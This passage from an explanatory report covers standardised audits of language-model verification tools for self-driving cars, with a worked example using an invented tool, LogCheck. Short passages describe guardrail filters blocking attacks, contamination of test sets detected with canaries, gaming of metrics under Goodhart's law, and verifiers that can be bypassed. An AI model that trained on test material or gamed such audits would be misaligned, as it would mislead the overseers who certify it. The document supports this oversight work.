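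A company could include a language model's test report in its evidence about a high-risk system, but that would not by itself place the high-risk duties on the language model. Those duties would apply directly to the model only if it also met the Act's definition of a high-risk system. The company therefore has to assess the tested system and the language model separately. The 2027 and 2028 dates are not deadlines for qualifying verification tools.

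### Where a fidelity metric could count

The FAA's circular, Pothon's guide to DO-330 and ISO's summaries of its draft and of ISO/PAS 8800 don't call for a reasoning fidelity metric. The tool-qualification rules mainly address whether the tool does what its user needs. A tool that gives correct verdicts but poor explanations could meet them if the company relied only on the verdicts.

The explanations become relevant if the company also relies on them. Suppose the model correctly reports 95 of 100 failures but names the right cause for only 70. An engineer who only needs to know which runs to investigate can use its verdicts. If she also uses its explanations to decide what to repair, up to 25 of the 95 reports could lead her to the wrong part. Under DO-330, the company would then have a good reason to require correct explanations in the Tool Operational Requirements, and a grounding score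 could help show whether the tool met that requirement.

A carmaker could also use a fidelity metric to support its claim that reviewers would notice the tool's errors, but an average score could mislead. In the earlier example, the model wrongly passed 20 of 1,000 drives. If its explanations were accurate for the other 980, its grounding score would be 98%. Reviewers who read only the explanations might still miss all 20 errors, because "the road was clear" reads the same whether or not it is true. To support the claim, the carmaker would have to measure how many of those 20 explanations led a reviewer to check the video.

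## How would a standardised audit work?

Under the qualification rules, each user writes a tool's requirements and tests the tool against them. In a standardised audit, an outside party would test every tool by the same procedure, so a carmaker could compare suppliers without repeating the tests. Three schemes published in 2026 supply parts of such a procedure, but each was designed for another purpose and would need changes before it could be used on a verification tool.

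### What a verdict rests on

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks methods of checking a language model's reasoning according to where the standard of correctness comes from and what passing the check guarantees. The driving examples in the table do not come from the paper.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own judgement | A model watches the video and reports a clear road |
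| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the text or code | A program looks for the word "stop" |
| L2 | Measurements, correct labels or another independent source | A program compares the recorded speed with a limit |
| L3 | A complete proof of one property | A model checker shows that a formally described controller never exceeds a limit |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | A compiler rules out a whole class of memory errors |
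| L5 | A complete check of any property | Impossible |

A level applies to one claim, not to a whole tool. The same tool could be at L2 when it reports a speed and at L0 when it reports that the road is clear. Getting the same answer about the road from a second language model doesn't raise the level, because both models may make the same mistake for the same reason.

Yin also separates correctness from completeness. In one experiment, a mathematical problem had the answers 0 and 2, but the language model proposed only 2. The checking software substituted 2, confirmed that it worked and passed the answer, because it could not detect that 0 was missing. Testing a tool on recorded drives has the same limit, because no number of recordings can show that they include every kind of mistake. Yin therefore caps checks of open-ended facts about the world at L2, and these would include checks of what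 is on a public road.

An audit would have to report a measured error rate beside the level, because the level doesn't show how often a system fails. Yin places the input filter of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for screening what enters and leaves a language model, at L0, yet the filter stopped all 30 attempts at each of two kinds of attack.

Independent human raters also need to test the scale, because none have used it yet. Language models that applied Yin's rules agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.77 to 0.84) but only moderately with Yin (0.43 to 0.55).

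### Whether the check matches the claim

A check can succeed and still test the wrong thing. The stopping rule that Mayumu and colleagues used, for example, accepts a car that stops just beyond a pedestrian.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose an audit for this problem in AI-produced research results. It has nine steps:

1. Take the claim in the form its author froze before any checks ran.
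2. Extract the claims again from the original text.
3. Map which check covers which claim.
4. Look for technical traps, such as a tolerance that is too loose.
5. Translate each check literally back into a sentence.
6. Change one condition at a time and run the check again.
7. Compare the new map with the one the builders made.
8. Log every difference.
9. Propose a verdict for each claim.

Changing one condition would expose the faulty speed check. If an auditor moved the pedestrian in the log to a point the car had already passed, the tool would still approve the drive.

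The possible verdicts are "faithful", "proof-changed" (the claim holds, but by a different argument), "statement-changed" (the check established something else), "not proven" and "undecided". An ambiguous claim can lead to a verdict of "undecided". In a trial of the checking software, one claim was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is a rounded figure and false if it is exact. The software tested both readings and left the choice to a person.

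To use this audit on verification tools, someone would have to write default definitions for driving terms such as "stop" and "yield". The audit also examines claims one at a time, so it would need a sampling plan for a tool that issues thousands of verdicts. How well the audit works is unknown. Eigner and colleagues ran the checking software on two mathematical claims but did not run the audit itself. They also acknowledge that an AI auditor may miss the same errors as the AI that built the checks.

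### How much an audit can rule out

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grade the audit rather than the system. They apply to outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Use of the system and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
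| AAL-2 | Some internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full access and continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Full access, with safeguards against deliberate deception | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors trust much of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but a company could still deliberately deceive them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable, and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year.

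These levels set no pass mark for a tool's accuracy. The evidence about a verification tool is spread across several companies. The supplier has the instructions, another developer may have the language model, and the carmaker has the recordings. An audit contract would have to cover all of these companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain even for AI developers, but an audit of one narrow tool should cost less.

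### A worked example: the claim and the versions

The following audit is an illustration. LogCheck is an invented tool, and its results are invented too.

A carmaker records the text and plans produced by the vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives its cars. LogCheck uses a language model to review each record alongside the video and a lane map. It judges grounding and reasoning-action consistency separately, and explains each alarm in a sentence. The carmaker wants to use the alarms to choose which recordings its engineers watch.

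According to the supplier, LogCheck "catches cars that don't do what they say". Here "do" could refer to the planned trajectory or to the motion carried out, and the Commit2Drive results showed how far the two can differ. The auditors split the claim in two, as Eigner and colleagues recommend for ambiguous claims, and the carmaker chooses the version about plans. The auditors then test this claim: "In daytime city driving, LogCheck misses fewer than 1% of the cases in which the planned trajectory doesn't carry out the announced manoeuvre."

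Before they see any results, the auditors write down the number of tests, the scoring rules and the acceptance limits. They also record a hash of the model, the instructions, the settings and the scoring software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. *SimVerity* (2026), which compares AI agents in simulation and on physical equipment, describes locking monitors and thresholds in this way before opening the test data.

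If LogCheck's model runs on a remote server, the auditors can't hash it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool with the same problem. The tool logs a hash of every prompt and response, because fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same output from every provider. Such a log shows what the tool received and returned, but can't prove that the provider left the model unchanged.

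### Choosing the oracle

Auditors can check an announced stop against the speeds in the planned trajectory, but people have to study the video and the map to check a lane change or a nudge.

A second language model would be cheaper, but if it shared LogCheck's errors, the audit would count those mistakes as successes. Adding more models wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem in software testing, where several accepted programs can agree because they share a hidden defect.

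The best available remedy is to use measurements where they exist and people for the rest. A language model only suggests labels, which people then recheck. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit for language models, similarly never lets a judge's score override a verified oracle, and it records disagreements between the two.

Human annotators also disagree. For a set of hazardous scenes in *Drive the Thoughts*, a second annotator agreed with only 14 of 18 consistency labels. The oracle therefore needs an "undecided" label, but excluding undecided cases can make the tool look more accurate than it is. *KernelAudit* (2026), an audit of software that validates AI-written code for graphics cards, reports error rates for the 569 of 716 records that its oracle could decide, and the rest may well have been harder.

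Suppose LogCheck's two annotators agree on 299 mismatches and dispute another 21 cases. LogCheck flags all 299, a miss rate of 0%, but only 15 of the disputed cases. If the six it didn't flag were real mismatches and the other 15 were not, its miss rate would be 6/305, or about 2%. The audit report should give both rates.

### Finding enough test cases

DriveAlignBench is public, so a language model may have seen its test cases during training, and a high score could partly reflect memory. The auditors therefore use private recordings that the carmaker made after they froze LogCheck's version.

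Brundage and colleagues also recommend that companies agree not to keep test material or train on it, and that auditors consider hiding distinctive markers, called canaries, in the files. If a later model reproduces a canary, it was probably trained on the files. The absence of canaries in its output doesn't rule this out, so new recordings are better protection.

The number of recordings follows from the 1% limit. If LogCheck really missed 1% of mismatches, its chance of catching all of n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. For 299 cases,

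0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

which is just under 5%. Zero misses in 299 independent tests therefore supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026) gives the general upper limit after n clean tests at confidence c as

1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

By this formula, an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate requires 29 tests without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that small tests often miss rare failures. If a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a set of 313 prompts will produce no harmful output 73% of the time.

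A standard would also have to specify the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certification with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a much more cautious limit, so auditors would need about 15,000 clean tests to support the same claim.

If LogCheck missed one case, the auditors would need 473 tests in total to support the 1% limit. They fix the number of tests beforehand because, if they could add 174 tests after seeing a miss in the first 299, a tool that really missed 1% of cases would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

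Mismatches may be rare in ordinary driving. If 1% of recordings contain one, the annotators have to review about 32,000 recordings to find the 320 agreed and disputed cases. At two minutes per recording, this takes each annotator roughly 1,070 hours. They can't save time by having LogCheck select the candidates, because the mismatches it misses would be left out of the test. Artificial mismatches, such as text with "left" changed to "right", would take less time to collect but might be easier to spot. The auditors take only one moment from each drive, because neighbouring moments show the same scene and aren't independent.

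### Repeated runs

LogCheck may give different verdicts on the same recording, so the auditors run it three times on each. The 897 runs still count as 299 tests, and the auditors count a mismatch as missed if any of its three runs misses it. Even so, if LogCheck misses a particular mismatch only occasionally, three runs will often not reveal it.

*Drive the Thoughts* also used three runs for each judge, but its main results come from the run with the median F1. That is reasonable for comparing judges, but an audit should report all three runs, because a carmaker that runs the tool once may get a result as poor as the worst of them.

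### False alarms when mismatches are rare

The audit also needs a separate limit on false alarms. The best monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* had a recall of 81% and wrongly flagged 5.4% of matching pairs. Its precision was 84% on a test set where 26% of the pairs were mismatches. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be lower if mismatches were rarer.

Suppose the same monitor reviews 10,000 recordings, of which 1% are mismatches:

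- It catches 81 of the 100 mismatches.
- It wrongly flags 5.4% of the 9,900 matching recordings, or about 535.
- Its precision is 81 / (81 + 535), or about 13%.

Engineers would watch more than six harmless recordings for every real mismatch they found. At the same recall, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct.

The auditors set LogCheck's limit at 1% and test it on 2,000 matching recordings. It raises eight false alarms, or 0.4%, with an upper 95% limit of about 0.7%. But three of the eight come from the 200 recordings made in rain. If it rains during 30% of customers' driving, the expected rate is

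0.7 × 5/1,800 + 0.3 × 3/200 ≈ 0.64%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of reweighting when the test conditions differ from those in use. Because the auditors estimated the rate in rain from only three alarms, they can no longer rule out an overall rate above 1%. They have to test more rainy recordings or restrict the certificate to the weather they tested.

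### Separate scores and limits

The limits in the table are choices for this example, and the upper limits are at 95% confidence.

| What the auditors score | Acceptance limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: missed mismatches | Below 1% | 0 of 299, upper limit 0.997% | Passed on agreed cases |
| Consistency: false alarms | Below 1% | 8 of 2,000, upper limit 0.7% | Passed for the tested weather |
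| Grounding: missed false statements | Below 5% | 12 of 300, upper limit 6.4% | Not shown |
| Grounding: false alarms | Below 5% | 40 of 2,000, upper limit 2.6% | Passed |
| Consistency alarms with the right explanation | At least 90% | 251 of 299, or 84% | Failed |
| Causal dependence | None | No test | Not covered |

LogCheck missed 4% of the false statements about the scene, but 300 cases are too few to show that the true rate is below 5%. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 1,540 cases. Causal dependence has no score because nobody edited the driving VLA's text. If LogCheck reports that the car braked because of its stated reason, the auditors mark that claim "undecided".

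The supplier might prefer a single score. Averaging the five success rates gives 95.5%, which hides the poor explanations and lets the supplier make up for them with better results on the other measures. Brundage and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to work towards a measure once it becomes a target. Rewarding a consistency score in training carries the same risk. Setting a separate limit for each rate stops good results from offsetting poor ones, though a supplier can still tune the tool to each limit. The auditors can make that harder by changing the test cases and checking some outputs without announcing which.

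Based on these results, the carmaker could use LogCheck's consistency alarms to choose recordings in the tested conditions, but it should not use the explanations to decide what to repair.

### Access and independence

If the supplier refuses to show which video frames LogCheck received, the auditors can still count its errors, but they can't tell whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or never received a frame that showed her.

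*AuditKIT* runs a scorer only if the log contains the fields it needs, and otherwise reports which field is missing. LogCheck's auditors can report an untested claim as "not covered" instead of passed. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, which is called an adverse inference. If the carmaker has a legitimate reason to withhold video, such as the faces and home addresses in it, the auditors can examine it on the carmaker's premises.

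A complete log may still not justify a verdict. *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) distinguishes a complete record from a sufficient one. If LogCheck reported a clear road when the sun had blinded the camera, the log could contain every frame and still show that the report had no basis.

The auditors should own no shares in the companies involved, and their fee should not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that these rules are not enough if the audited company chooses the auditor, because the auditor may hope to be hired again. It would help if the carmaker paid instead of the supplier, but a carmaker that has already built its process around LogCheck also wants it to pass. A body that assigns auditors and has a second team repeat some audits would be a stronger safeguard.

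The audit can also contain errors. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) recommends testing the verifier for weaknesses such as bypass, adaptive selection and invalid scoring rules. The paper's own checking procedure failed on two of them. LogCheck's auditors could plant wrong verdicts among its outputs and confirm that their scoring software finds every one.

### After a model update

Three months later, the supplier replaces LogCheck's language model. The hash no longer matches, so the certificate doesn't cover the new version. Brundage and colleagues likewise want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change.

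The auditors first run the new version on the old recordings. A new miss would let them reject it quickly, but a clean result would be weak evidence, because the supplier could have used the first audit's findings to tune the tool. They need 299 fresh mismatches to support the same claim. Testing on 29 would only support a claim that the miss rate is below 10%.

Frequent updates also give a poor tool more chances to pass. If the supplier submits ten versions that each miss 1% of mismatches, and the auditors test each on 299 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is

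1 − (1 − 0.0495)¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The certificate should therefore list every failed attempt. If the auditors know in advance that there will be up to ten attempts, they can require 528 clean tests in each, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5%. Running that many tests is expensive, so the carmaker would probably keep using the certified version and submit only the updates it intends to adopt.
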